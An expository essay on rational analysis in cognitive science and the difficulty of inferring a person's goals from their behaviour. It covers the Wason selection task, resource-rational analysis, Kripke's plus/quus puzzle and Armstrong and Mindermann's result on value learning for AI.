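John R. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, set out the method of rational analysis in 1990. He wanted to predict what the mind does without first working out its mechanisms. As he explained in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment rather than from assumptions about the structure of the mind. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* lists six steps in the method, and Anderson's analysis of memory illustrates each one.

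1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system. Memory should retrieve the facts a person needs now, without wasting effort on the rest.
2. Model the environment. The theorist estimates how likely a person is to need a fact again, given how recently and how often they needed it before.
3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computation. Memories come up one at a time, and checking each one has a cost.
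4. Derive the best behaviour from these assumptions. Memory should check the likeliest candidates first and stop when p × G < C, where p is the chance that the next memory is the one needed, G is the gain from finding it and C is the cost of checking. If G is 20 and C is 1, the search should stop when p falls below 5%.
5. Compare the predictions with experiments. People do recall recent and often-used facts more easily.
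6. If the predictions fail, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The theorist sets the goal in the first step and doesn't check it with the person in any later step. In the sixth step, the theorist may change the goal, but only because the predictions were wrong. The goals are also those of "the cognitive system", which may differ from the person's. For example, someone who lies awake going over a humiliating remark from last Tuesday would rather forget it, even though their memory is working much as the analysis predicts, since the remark is recent and they have recalled it many times.

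### Four cards

The most disputed case is the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. An experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that any card with an A has a 2 on its back, and asks which cards you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

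Only an A without a 2 breaks the rule, so logically you should turn the A and the 7. Turning the 2 can't expose a violation, because the rule allows other letters to have a 2. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites results in which 4% of people chose the A and the 7, 46% chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, and 7% chose the A, the 2 and the 7. If these people were trying to find a counterexample, most of them did it badly.

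Oaksford and Chater attributed a different goal to reasoners. Suppose you wonder whether eating tripe makes people sick, and you meet four people. One has eaten tripe, one hasn't, one feels sick and one feels fine. You would surely ask the tripe eater how they feel. You might then ask the sick person whether they ate tripe, because few people eat it, and a "yes" would be a striking coincidence if tripe were harmless. The person who feels fine could refute your suspicion if they had eaten tripe, but they probably haven't, so asking them would most likely be a waste of time.

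The model makes this precise by comparing two hypotheses. One is that the rule holds, and the other is that the letters and numbers are unrelated. It measures uncertainty in bits:

I = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H), summed over the hypotheses

Uncertainty is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The value of turning a card is how much it would reduce this uncertainty, averaged over what might be on the back.

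Suppose that the hypotheses start out equally likely, that one card in ten has an A, and that one in ten of the cards without an A has a 2. If the rule holds, the back of the A must be a 2. If the letters and numbers are unrelated, it is a 2 only one time in ten. The probability of finding a 2 is therefore (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%. Finding one raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 91%, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Finding anything else refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty. On average, 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, remain, so turning the A gains 0.76 bits.

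The back of the 2 is an A with probability 53% if the rule holds and 10% if it doesn't. Finding an A raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 84%, and finding any other letter lowers it to 34%, for an average information gain of 0.16 bits. An A on the back of the 7 would refute the rule, but the chance of finding one is only 5%. Otherwise, the probability of the rule rises from 50% to 53%. The average gain from turning over the 7 is 0.05 bits. Turning over the K provides no information about the rule, because the chance of a 2 on its back is the same under both hypotheses.

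The table compares these figures with a case where half the cards have an A and half of the others have a 2. The last column gives the chance of finding a counterexample when As and 2s are both rare.

| Card | Gain in bits, A and 2 rare | Gain in bits, A and 2 common | Chance of a counterexample, A and 2 rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 5% |
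| K | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When A and 2 are rare, someone who wants information and can turn two cards should choose the A and the 2, as 46% of people did. The ranking of the cards by expected information also matches how often people turned each one in 34 experiments with 845 participants: the A 89% of the time, the 2 62%, the 7 25% and the K 16%.

This result depends on rarity, because the 7 becomes much more valuable than the 2 when A and 2 are common. Oaksford and Chater argue that rarity is a sensible default because most words apply to few things. They note in *Optimal data selection* (2003) that very few things are tables, cars or gorillas. Even some who accepted a Bayesian approach objected to theirs. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater reply to one such critic, Donald Laming, who held that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic.

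So the 46% may have wanted a counterexample and overlooked the 7, or they may have wanted information and chosen well. An AI that adopted their reasoning without their limits would behave differently in the two cases. Suppose a restaurant owner asks it whether the oysters are making customers ill. After questioning everyone known to have eaten oysters, an AI looking only for counterexamples would next question the customers who feel fine, while one looking for information would next question those who are ill.

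### Could more evidence settle it?

A task's instructions don't fully show what the reasoner wants. Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true, which people can do by looking for counterexamples or by gathering evidence on both sides. What they think the rule covers also matters. The back of the 2 is irrelevant if the rule is about only these four cards, but if they are a sample from a larger deck, it is evidence about the rest.

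Paying people for correct answers can rule out low effort as the reason for their mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave a version of the task to students in Nairobi. A friend claims that in a special deck, every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the logical choice is the 8 and the brown card. Some students could earn about $1.30 for choosing exactly these cards, while others could earn about $130, more than their median monthly income. The students offered the larger bonus took about 30% longer but did no better. Across all pay levels, only 14% chose correctly.

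These students presumably wanted the money, and most of them failed to get it. But the researchers paid for the logical answer, so a student who sincerely thought the green card would help to show whether the friend was lying would have lost the bonus by following the information model. The experiment shows that the usual choice isn't due to a lack of effort, but it doesn't show what the students were trying to find out.

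The result is also awkward for the information model because even numbers aren't rare, and nothing in the puzzle suggests that green cards are. If half the cards are even and half of the odd ones are green, the values are those in the "common" column of the table, where the brown card's value is about fifteen times the green card's. Oaksford and Chater could reply that people carry over their usual expectation of rarity to an unfamiliar deck. Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen found in 2000 that people do tend to assume rarity when they hear an "if–then" statement. But if the students did this, their choices suited their everyday experience rather than this puzzle.

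People's explanations of their choices can mislead too. If the rule is that a card with an A must *not* have a 2 on its back, the cards that could break it are the A and the 2. People still tend to choose the A and the 2, and now they are logically correct. In a 1975 study, Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people for their reasons. People tended to say they were trying to prove the negative rule false, but the same people tended to say they were trying to prove the ordinary rule true. Wason and Evans suspected that people were choosing the cards the rule mentioned and finding a reason afterwards. If that is right, neither goal led people to choose those cards.

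Experiments can sometimes distinguish between two possible goals when the goals predict different choices. Some psychologists think that people doing the task consider the harm a wrong conclusion could do, as they would when deciding whether to drink from a well that might make them ill. If so, people who doubt the rule should choose the 7 more often than the 2. On the information account, doubt should make no difference. Oaksford and Chater report that in one experiment 55.3% of people who believed the rule turned the card corresponding to the 7, compared with 54.9% of those who disbelieved it. This counts against the idea that people always consider such harm, though Oaksford and Chater accept that they do when a problem makes the harm clear.

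The clearest evidence comes from cases where people know the goal before they start. Enke and colleagues also asked the students to imagine that they had to enforce a minimum drinking age in a bar or lose their job. The cards showed a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. This task has the same logical form as the puzzle about the deck, but 57% chose correctly. Oaksford and Chater explain such cases with a separate model, in which people try to catch rule-breakers. Their view of the goal is hard to dispute here, but they didn't have to infer it from the choices, because the instructions supplied it.

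### Whose goal is it?

Even a well-supported goal may not be the person's. Suppose a parent wakes at every small noise from the baby's room. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived. The part of the brain that listens during sleep can be described as trying never to miss a cry, even if that means many false alarms. The parent wants the baby to be safe but also wants to sleep. A rational analysis could assume any of these goals and predict much the same waking. But an AI that pursued the listening system's goal with better hearing would wake the parent more often, when the parent would prefer a monitor that responded only to real crying.

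(Evolution doesn't literally want anything. To call reproduction its goal is shorthand for saying that traits which increased reproduction spread.)

Psychologists have long known that people's own goals can differ from those that evolution favoured. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, studied why some people reason better than others. Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, summarize Stanovich and West as separating evolutionary rationality from normative rationality, and fast, automatic "System 1" thinking from slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Stanovich and West hold that System 2 mainly serves normative rationality, which for them includes the person's own goals, while System 1 is more closely tuned to what helped our ancestors reproduce.

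On this view, the few people who choose the A and the 7 matter because they tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so the common choice may reflect a limit that more deliberate thinking removes. Oaksford and Chater instead propose that at most about 10% of students have learned explicit rules of logic and use them here, while the rest rely on strategies that work well in daily life.

David Over and Jonathan Evans drew a related distinction in 1996. People are rational in the first sense if they think and act in ways that reliably achieve their goals, and in the second if they have good reasons for what they do according to a normative theory, such as logic. A person who finds things out efficiently but couldn't justify the method is rational only in the first sense. We can't tell what a person's goals are just from knowing that they are rational in either sense.

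Other researchers think evolutionary goals are the right standard. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that logic and probability theory help with modern problems, such as producing scientific knowledge, but that nothing justifies measuring human rationality against them. From an evolutionary perspective, they write, these theories serve "the wrong goals". An evolutionary standard is reasonable for studying why the mind has its abilities, but it would be a bad way to decide what an AI should do for a patient with a test result, because the patient has a modern problem and wants it solved.

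The origin of a goal doesn't show whether a person endorses it. People probably like sweet things because sugar was a useful and scarce source of energy. They can endorse that liking at a birthday party but regret it when they have tooth decay. Parents don't love their children any less when they learn why parental love evolved. To find out what people endorse, we have to look at their attitude to the goal as well as its origin.

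### The answer evolution would give

The assumption that behaviour is optimal needs justification, and natural selection is one of the few processes that could justify it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer human values from rational analysis, because the best reason to think that a behaviour serves some goal well is often also a reason to think that the goal is reproduction.

In an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Christiano warns that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing would probably be something like "reproductive success", which "isn't the answer we are looking for". An AI with that answer would treat contraception as a mistake. It might advise a man who wanted two children to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, and explain his reluctance as a failure to adapt to modern medicine.

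In Christiano's view, an AI that is meant to do better than a person has to keep some of the person's behaviour and discard whatever its model of human mistakes treats as an error. A couple's use of contraception, for example, is an error if they want as many descendants as possible, but part of a good plan if they want a family of a particular size.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a similar objection to theories that treat human biases as a good use of limited thinking power. They write that such theories could in principle show that many biases were optimal in some ancestral range of environments, but that doing so looks extremely difficult and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". They also prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's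 reward function.

Learning could also justify the assumption, since people get better at what they practise. The goal would then be closer to what the person wants, but the two could still differ. For example, a gambler's brain may learn very efficiently to seek the excitement of a near miss even if the gambler wishes it didn't.

### Models that can fit too much

Critics of Bayesian models complain more broadly that theorists have too many choices. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued against what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behaviour from the environment and the principle of optimality alone. They thought the explanations depended largely on hypotheses and probabilities that theorists chose, often without measuring anything in the environment. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many of the models to "just-so stories". A theorist who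 finds that people don't behave optimally can change the prior, the likelihoods or the utility function until the behaviour counts as optimal. Simpler models that don't assume optimality often fit just as well.

The utility function matters most here because it specifies the goal. If a theorist adjusts it to fix a failed prediction, the new version may fit the data well but have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

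Tom Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that most Bayesians don't claim people are optimal. Bayesians use the theory as a framework for stating hypotheses about the mind, and they can test and reject particular models built within it. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that a model's success doesn't show that people are optimally pursuing the goal in it.

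Supporters have also measured some things that theorists used to assume. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes a test of Anderson's analysis of memory that used *New York Times* headlines. When a word appears in a headline, readers need to recall what it refers to before they can decide whether to read on. Words reappeared in a pattern similar to the one Anderson had assumed. Later work with Twitter and Reddit posts led to changes in the model and more precise predictions. Researchers can therefore check the environment assumed in the second step, but they can't use headlines in the same way to find out whether people want to remember what they remember.

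Oaksford and Chater have defended the information model against the charge that it could fit anything. In 2003, they fitted a revised version to the 34 experiments by adjusting how rare people took the two terms of the rule to be. The best fit gave average probabilities of 0.22 for the first term and 0.27 for the second. Anderson had found similar figures, 0.25 for a cause and 0.27 for its effect, in an unrelated task about judging causes. There are also results the model could not fit under any setting, such as everyone turning all four cards.

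They compared the information model with a model representing two rival theories, which hold that people reason by logic but interpret the rule in different ways or don't think it through. Statistical tests rejected each model for only one of the 34 experiments. Across all the experiments together, the tests rejected the rival but not the information model. This favours the information model, but the rival fitted nearly as well while assuming quite different reasoning, so a good fit is weak evidence about what people are trying to do.

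Later comparisons haven't settled the argument. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes a meta-analysis of 228 experiments, in which Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Phil Johnson-Laird concluded that people intuitively choose cards that match the rule but choose possible counterexamples when they deliberate. According to *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), their analysis eliminated all but one of fifteen later theories. Critics replied that Ragni and his colleagues' own model often fails to fit the data, and that the data can't determine its settings. Since psychologists still disagree about how people reason in a four-card task after half a century, it seems optimistic to expect behaviour to reveal what people want from a career or a marriage.

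### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis is an attempt to repair one of the weaknesses of rational analysis, its neglect of how hard thinking is. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set it out in 2020. In a simplified form, their definition of the best strategy is

h* = the h in H that maximizes E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Here H is the set of strategies the mind can run, u is the value of the result, and the cost term covers the time, effort and other resources that thinking uses. The best strategy is therefore the one in H that best balances the value of its result against the resources it uses.

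Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, gives the example of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers. Suppose you decide whether to play by imagining five rounds. If you imagine each outcome as often as it really happens, none of the five will include the bullet (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, of the time. Someone with little time to think does better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. The same strategy makes people worry too much about sharks when deciding whether to go snorkelling.

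Resource-rational analysis improves on analyses that ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. A researcher using one of those might conclude that people who stay out of the water dislike snorkelling or are irrational. With resource-rational analysis, the researcher could recognize that they may enjoy it as much as anyone but be using a sensible shortcut that gives the wrong answer here. Griffiths therefore hopes that it will help AI systems work out what people want.

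It still needs a goal, because u is in the formula before the analysis begins. Including effort can even make the goal harder to identify. Suppose that A and 2 are rare in the card task, and that people turn every card whose value on its own is greater than the effort of turning it. The table shows which levels of effort would make each common choice the best one. For someone who wants a counterexample, finding one has a value of 1.

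| Cards chosen | Share of people | Cost if they want information | Cost if they want a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and 2 | 46% | 0.05 to 0.16 bits | none fits |
| A | 33% | 0.16 to 0.76 bits | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| A, 2 and 7 | 7% | under 0.05 bits | none fits |
| A and 7 | 4% | none fits | under 0.05 |

These four choices cover 90% of people, and each is optimal for some combination of goal and cost. A third of people turned only the A, and they could have had either goal. Even turning the A and the 7 would suit someone who wanted information if A and 2 were common instead of rare.

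Measuring the effort of thinking separately would help. If people choose badly because careful thought isn't worth the effort, a large enough reward should make them choose better. Enke and colleagues point out that their results cast doubt on such explanations, since a hundredfold increase in pay made the students think for longer but hardly improved their answers. A defender can reply that most of the students didn't have the right strategy available, so no amount of pay could have led them to use it. That may well be true, but then the theorist also has to know which strategies belong in H.

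Some behaviour has little to do with limited calculation. When Griffiths presented these ideas, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them. Griffiths answered that the theory isn't meant to explain every case of suboptimal behaviour. A theorist could still use it to explain this one by assuming either that people value the taste of sugar highly or that they find self-control very hard. A helpful AI would bring them biscuits under the first assumption and hide the biscuits under the second.

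As Benthall and Lujan (2026) explain in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, resource-rational analysis includes the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's own utility function. Treating effort as a cost seems right for someone filling in a tax return, who would be glad to have an AI take over the thinking. But someone doing a crossword has chosen the effort, and an AI that filled in the grid would take away the activity they wanted.

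## Do facts about a person settle which competence model is theirs?

Even a record of what a person would do in every situation fits many competence models, some of which have opposite goals. Facts about the person's brain and what the person says can narrow the choice, but only with assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A version of the problem arises even for addition, where nobody seriously doubts what people are trying to do.

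### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When someone asks for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If that is what they meant, they should have answered 5. Every sum they had ever done fits both functions.

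Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about the person should make it false. The sceptic lets them cite any fact about their past behaviour or their mind, and assumes they remember everything perfectly. They might say they learned a general method, such as combining two heaps of marbles and counting them all. But they have only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can ask what they meant by "count".

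Kripke presented an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work without endorsing it, and he called its conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". But he noticed that the argument threatens linguistics, where a speaker's competence is supposed to consist of the rules they follow. If no fact determines which rule someone follows, no fact determines which competence model is theirs.

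### What a bigger brain would do

A person's inclination to say 125, not 5, doesn't rule out every version of quus. The sceptic can move the point where quus departs from plus to numbers so long that nobody could read them in a lifetime. The person isn't inclined to give any answer to such a sum, because they would die before they finished reading it. Miller and Chomsky's check on whether people know addition has the same limit, since it looks at what people do when they get a pencil and paper.

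A person would presumably give the right answer if they lived long enough and had a big enough brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Simon Blackburn's defence of this idea. He pointed out that a glass is fragile everywhere, since it would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though no ordinary glass would survive the journey. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same kind of object there, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, they would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean they have the potential to become world champion.

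There is also more than one way to enlarge a person's brain. One enlarged brain would add enormous numbers and another would "quadd" them, but both would agree with the person on every sum the person can do now. The right enlargement would keep the person's rule and remove only their limits. To identify it, we would already need to know which rule the person has and be able to tell that rule apart from limits such as memory, but the rule is what we were trying to find out.

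An AI that runs a competence model without human limits is an enlarged brain of this kind. It would be most useful in cases beyond those limits, where people's behaviour gives the least guidance.

People make mistakes, so what they tend to do is also a poor guide to what they mean. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will write 28 for 19 + 19. If by "+" they mean whatever function fits their answers, then 28 is correct, and they are doing a different operation, addition without carrying.

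In 2020, Jared Warren defended dispositions (what people tend to do) against this objection. He counts only the answers people give in normal situations, when they aren't drunk or exhausted, for example. On his account, a person means addition if they give the correct sum in the overwhelming majority of these cases and their share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as they do more sums. Someone who once wrote 183 instead of 193 could still mean addition by this test. Warren accepts that solving the problem of enormous numbers depends on solving the problem of mistakes.

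Critics reply that someone who means a function like quus but keeps getting it wrong could give the same pattern of answers. To exclude that person, they argue, Warren would have to include "the person means addition" in the description of a normal situation. Warren's defenders can answer that having this pattern of answers is all there is to meaning addition, so there is no hidden meaning that the answers could fail to match. That view seems reasonable for sums but is much harder to accept for wants, because most people think they can want something and keep failing to choose it.

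### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky called Kripke's challenge the most interesting general criticism of his approach, and spent a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986) on it. Scholz reports in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* that Chomsky held that statements about a speaker's internal language are true or false in much the same way as statements about the structure of benzene. Chemists also have limited evidence that fits more than one theory, and they choose the best one available. According to Mühlhölzer, Chomsky thinks the possibility of an empirical theory of our competence with "plus" is enough to refute Kripke.

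Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, thinks this kind of reply misses the point of a related argument by W. V. Quine. Suppose two grammars allow exactly the same English sentences. One group of Danish children learns English from a book of the first grammar and consults it when making sentences, while another group does the same with a book of the second. There is a fact about which grammar each group uses, because the children look up its rules. But native speakers don't look anything up and can't state the rules, and both grammars fit everything they say. Quine concluded that neither grammar is the one they really use. If he is right, more evidence wouldn't help linguists work out which of the two grammars a native speaker uses, because there is no fact about it to discover.

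Cain himself answers that the causal workings of the language faculty, the part of the brain that handles language, could make one set of rules the speaker's own. Psychologists have looked for signs of this. Scholz describes an early theory on which listeners take a fixed amount of time to process each grammatical rule. In the grammar of the day, passive sentences needed one more rule than active ones, so they should have taken longer to understand. Some early results fit the theory, but later experiments found no relation between the number of rules behind a sentence and the time it took to understand.

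In 1974, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett kept the grammar but dropped the assumption that listeners apply its rules one by one. That was a normal scientific move, but Scholz points out that if a theorist may assume any link between the grammar and what listeners do, almost any result will fit almost any grammar. Chomsky may be right that there is a fact about which rules a speaker uses, but to find it, researchers have to say what would count as a brain using one rule instead of another.

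Many people will be inclined to reject quus for a simpler reason, which is that it is needlessly complicated. David Lewis defended something close to this intuition in 1983. He wrote that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction", meaning the "or else 5" in its definition. Kripke had rejected simplicity as an answer, and his sympathizers add that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing theories about themselves. But an engineer who wants a machine to continue someone's sums can ignore this dispute, because addition is the simplest rule that fits the sums, and a machine that follows it will give answers the person accepts.

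### Which idealization?

With goals, the rival explanations are plausible, as readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal that morality is an idealized calculation soon noticed. A commenter named Richard asked what determines which idealized calculation a person has in mind. Another reader answered that it is whatever the brain computes when the person thinks about what they should do. Richard replied that this left the question open, because the physical facts about a brain fit many calculations, depending on how one idealizes the brain.

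Someone else suggested a test in which others show the person their supposed mistake. The person will correct it if they miscalculated, but will stay unmoved if they have different values. Richard suspected that this test would often give several answers. Suppose a man is unsure about eating meat. If he first reads a slaughterhouse worker's memoir, he becomes a vegetarian for life. If he first reads a book by a shepherd, he decides that good farming is fine, and no memoir will change his mind afterwards. He is corrected either way, and nothing in his original views seems to make one result the true one.

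The test also rules out being stubbornly wrong, because once someone stops listening to arguments, their remaining contradictions count as part of their values.

Another commenter replied that engineers build bridges that stand up without a perfect model of physics, so a slightly wrong model of morality might be good enough. This is fair if the candidate models are close together, but the vegetarian's and the meat-eater's are not very close, because they differ on whether it is acceptable to kill sheep for food.

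### Four accounts of a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this kind of doubt using a policy, a reward function and a planner. A policy, π, is what a person does in every possible situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy and how the world works, so it has nothing left to learn by watching the person.

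Suppose a person can have cake or salad and chooses the cake. Below are four explanations of that choice, each with the dish an AI would serve if it kept the person's reward function but replaced their planner with a perfect one.

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | The AI serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Cake |
| Wants salad but is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Adds 1.5 to anything sweet, then picks the higher total | Salad |
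| Wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Wants to avoid cake but chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Salad |

All four accounts predict that the person will choose the cake. Observing more meals won't decide between them, because each can explain those choices too. If the person chooses salad on Mondays, perhaps they want it more on Mondays, or their sweet tooth is weaker then, or Monday salad is part of the routine.

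This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, but that is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change the best choice. If people always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would resolve most of the other known ambiguities. The cake example is ambiguous because we allow that people make mistakes but don't know which ones.

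Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. They also prove the converse, that any planner able to produce a given policy does so for at least one reward function.

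An AI might hope to play safe and choose something tolerable whatever the person wants. The paper uses a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the AI follows, both measured by the person's true reward function. For any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × [ max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R) ]

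In words, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. With the cake and salad, the worst regret is 2, from serving a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An AI that always serves cake risks all of it. An AI that tosses a coin gets 0 on average where the best choice would get 1, so its regret is 1, exactly half the worst. It can't guarantee less than that. (This is a worst case over every reward function, however odd, so it doesn't show that high regret is likely.)

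### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations disposes of quus, so we might expect it to dispose of the person who eats cake out of perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something, which computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the shortest program for everything a certain person would do is a million lines long. Any account of their planner and reward function also yields their behaviour, once the planner is run on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a million lines. Some useless accounts are barely longer than that:

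- The person wants nothing and produces this behaviour by rote.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for every other, and picks the highest reward.
- The person wants *not* to do exactly what they do, and picks the lowest reward.

Each of these adds only a few lines to the million. An AI using the first would have no goal. One using the second would copy the person, including their slips, and one using the third would avoid everything the person does.

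Simplicity also doesn't help distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we take the correct account of the person, put a minus sign in front of the reward function, and have the planner reverse the sign before using it, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The two minus signs hardly lengthen the program, so a preference for short programs gives an AI almost no reason to think the person wants to be healthy rather than ill.

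These results assume a programming language in which reversing a sign or picking the highest number takes little code. Someone could invent a language that writes the correct account as a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule it out. Simplicity still doesn't identify the correct account when running time counts as well as code length, though the paper only sketches the proof. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three useless accounts above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others would take their place.

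They argue less formally that the account people would consider correct is longer than the simplest ones, because it has to include a great deal of detail about people's biases. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to get the size of such effects right for each person. They add that people have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is suggestive, but they label the claim a conjecture. Little depends on it, because even if the correct account were as short as the useless ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

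### The chance of rain

Assuming that people plan perfectly wouldn't remove the whole problem, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead a perfect planner to the same choice. Someone who takes an umbrella to work might think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet, or think rain is quite likely and mind getting wet less.

| Account | Chance of rain | Carry it, rain | Carry it, dry | Leave it, rain | Leave it, dry |
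|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a dry day | 20% | −1 | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| Thinks it could go either way | 50% | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 0 |

The utilities in the lower row are those in the upper row multiplied by 0.4 in rain and by 1.6 in dry weather. On both accounts, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it has −1.2, so the person carries it. The totals match for any other choice too, because expected utility is the sum of each probability times its utility, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

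Watching the person respond to evidence doesn't help settle which model is theirs if they follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the sky is clear, which is half as likely before rain as before a dry day. This lowers a 20% probability of rain to about 11%, and a 50% probability to about 33%. On either account the person now leaves the umbrella at home.

The accounts imply different actions when an AI replaces the person's beliefs with better ones. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 40%. With the utilities in the upper row, carrying the umbrella is better, with an expected utility of −1 against −2.4 for leaving it. With those in the lower row, leaving it is better, at −0.96 against −1.12. So an AI that improves only the person's weather forecasting has to know which account is true, but the person's choices could not reveal this.

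If we assume that an umbrella is equally annoying to carry in any weather, only the 20% account fits. The assumption is plausible, but some people feel silly carrying an umbrella in the sun. Bets on the weather have the same weakness, since a bet reveals a person's beliefs only if ten dollars is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one.

### An easy problem that nobody has solved

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any series of observations. The problem is "easy" because it removes all the practical difficulties, such as collecting the data, but Christiano still considers it wide open.

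Machine learning researchers usually choose the model that predicts best, but all four accounts of the cake predict perfectly. More accuracy only brings the AI closer to copying the person. The model of mistakes, which determines what the AI corrects and what it keeps, therefore "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", as Christiano puts it.

Most existing models of mistakes are simple ones that treat people as choosing at random, with better options more likely. That can be good enough for driving from one place to another, which people do fairly well, but Christiano doubts that it would work for designing a city. Suppose a planner routes a new road around an old market, which adds four minutes to everyone's journey. If the AI's model treats the detour as a mistake, the AI would run the road through the market.

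Christiano thinks that fully describing how people fall short of rationality may be as hard as fully describing their behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might answer the question of how they fall short, but he thinks it would more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

### Looking inside the brain

People can behave identically for different reasons, so it seems sensible to look at the reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing a big pot to him, having judged from his manner that he has the tens.

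If Alice were a program, we could read the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. Reading the code would settle which competence model was hers, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. Signals in a brain have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each one stands for.

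Suppose a scan of the person with the cake finds a signal that is stronger for cake than for salad, and a circuit that picks the option with the stronger signal. This looks like someone who wants cake. But a determined sceptic could say that the signal measures how much the person wants to *avoid* something, and that the circuit perversely picks the worst option. Both descriptions fit the same wiring. To reject the sceptic's description, we can point out that the signal goes with pleasure and that the person will work to get more of what causes it, but we have to assume that these are marks of wanting. That assumption seems safe, so the scan makes the perverse account very hard to believe. It also counts against the idea that the person acts by rote, since something in the brain is comparing the options.

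The scan helps less with the person who wants salad but is weak-willed, because a craving can also produce a strong signal associated with pleasure. At best, researchers might find two systems in conflict, one favouring the cake and the other the diet. They would still have to decide which system to count as the planner's weakness and which as the person's goal.

### Asking the person

If a person tells the AI that they want to eat salad, that statement is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes it. They may say it because it is true, or because they want to sound disciplined. Any explanation of why they eat cake can be extended to explain why they say they want salad.

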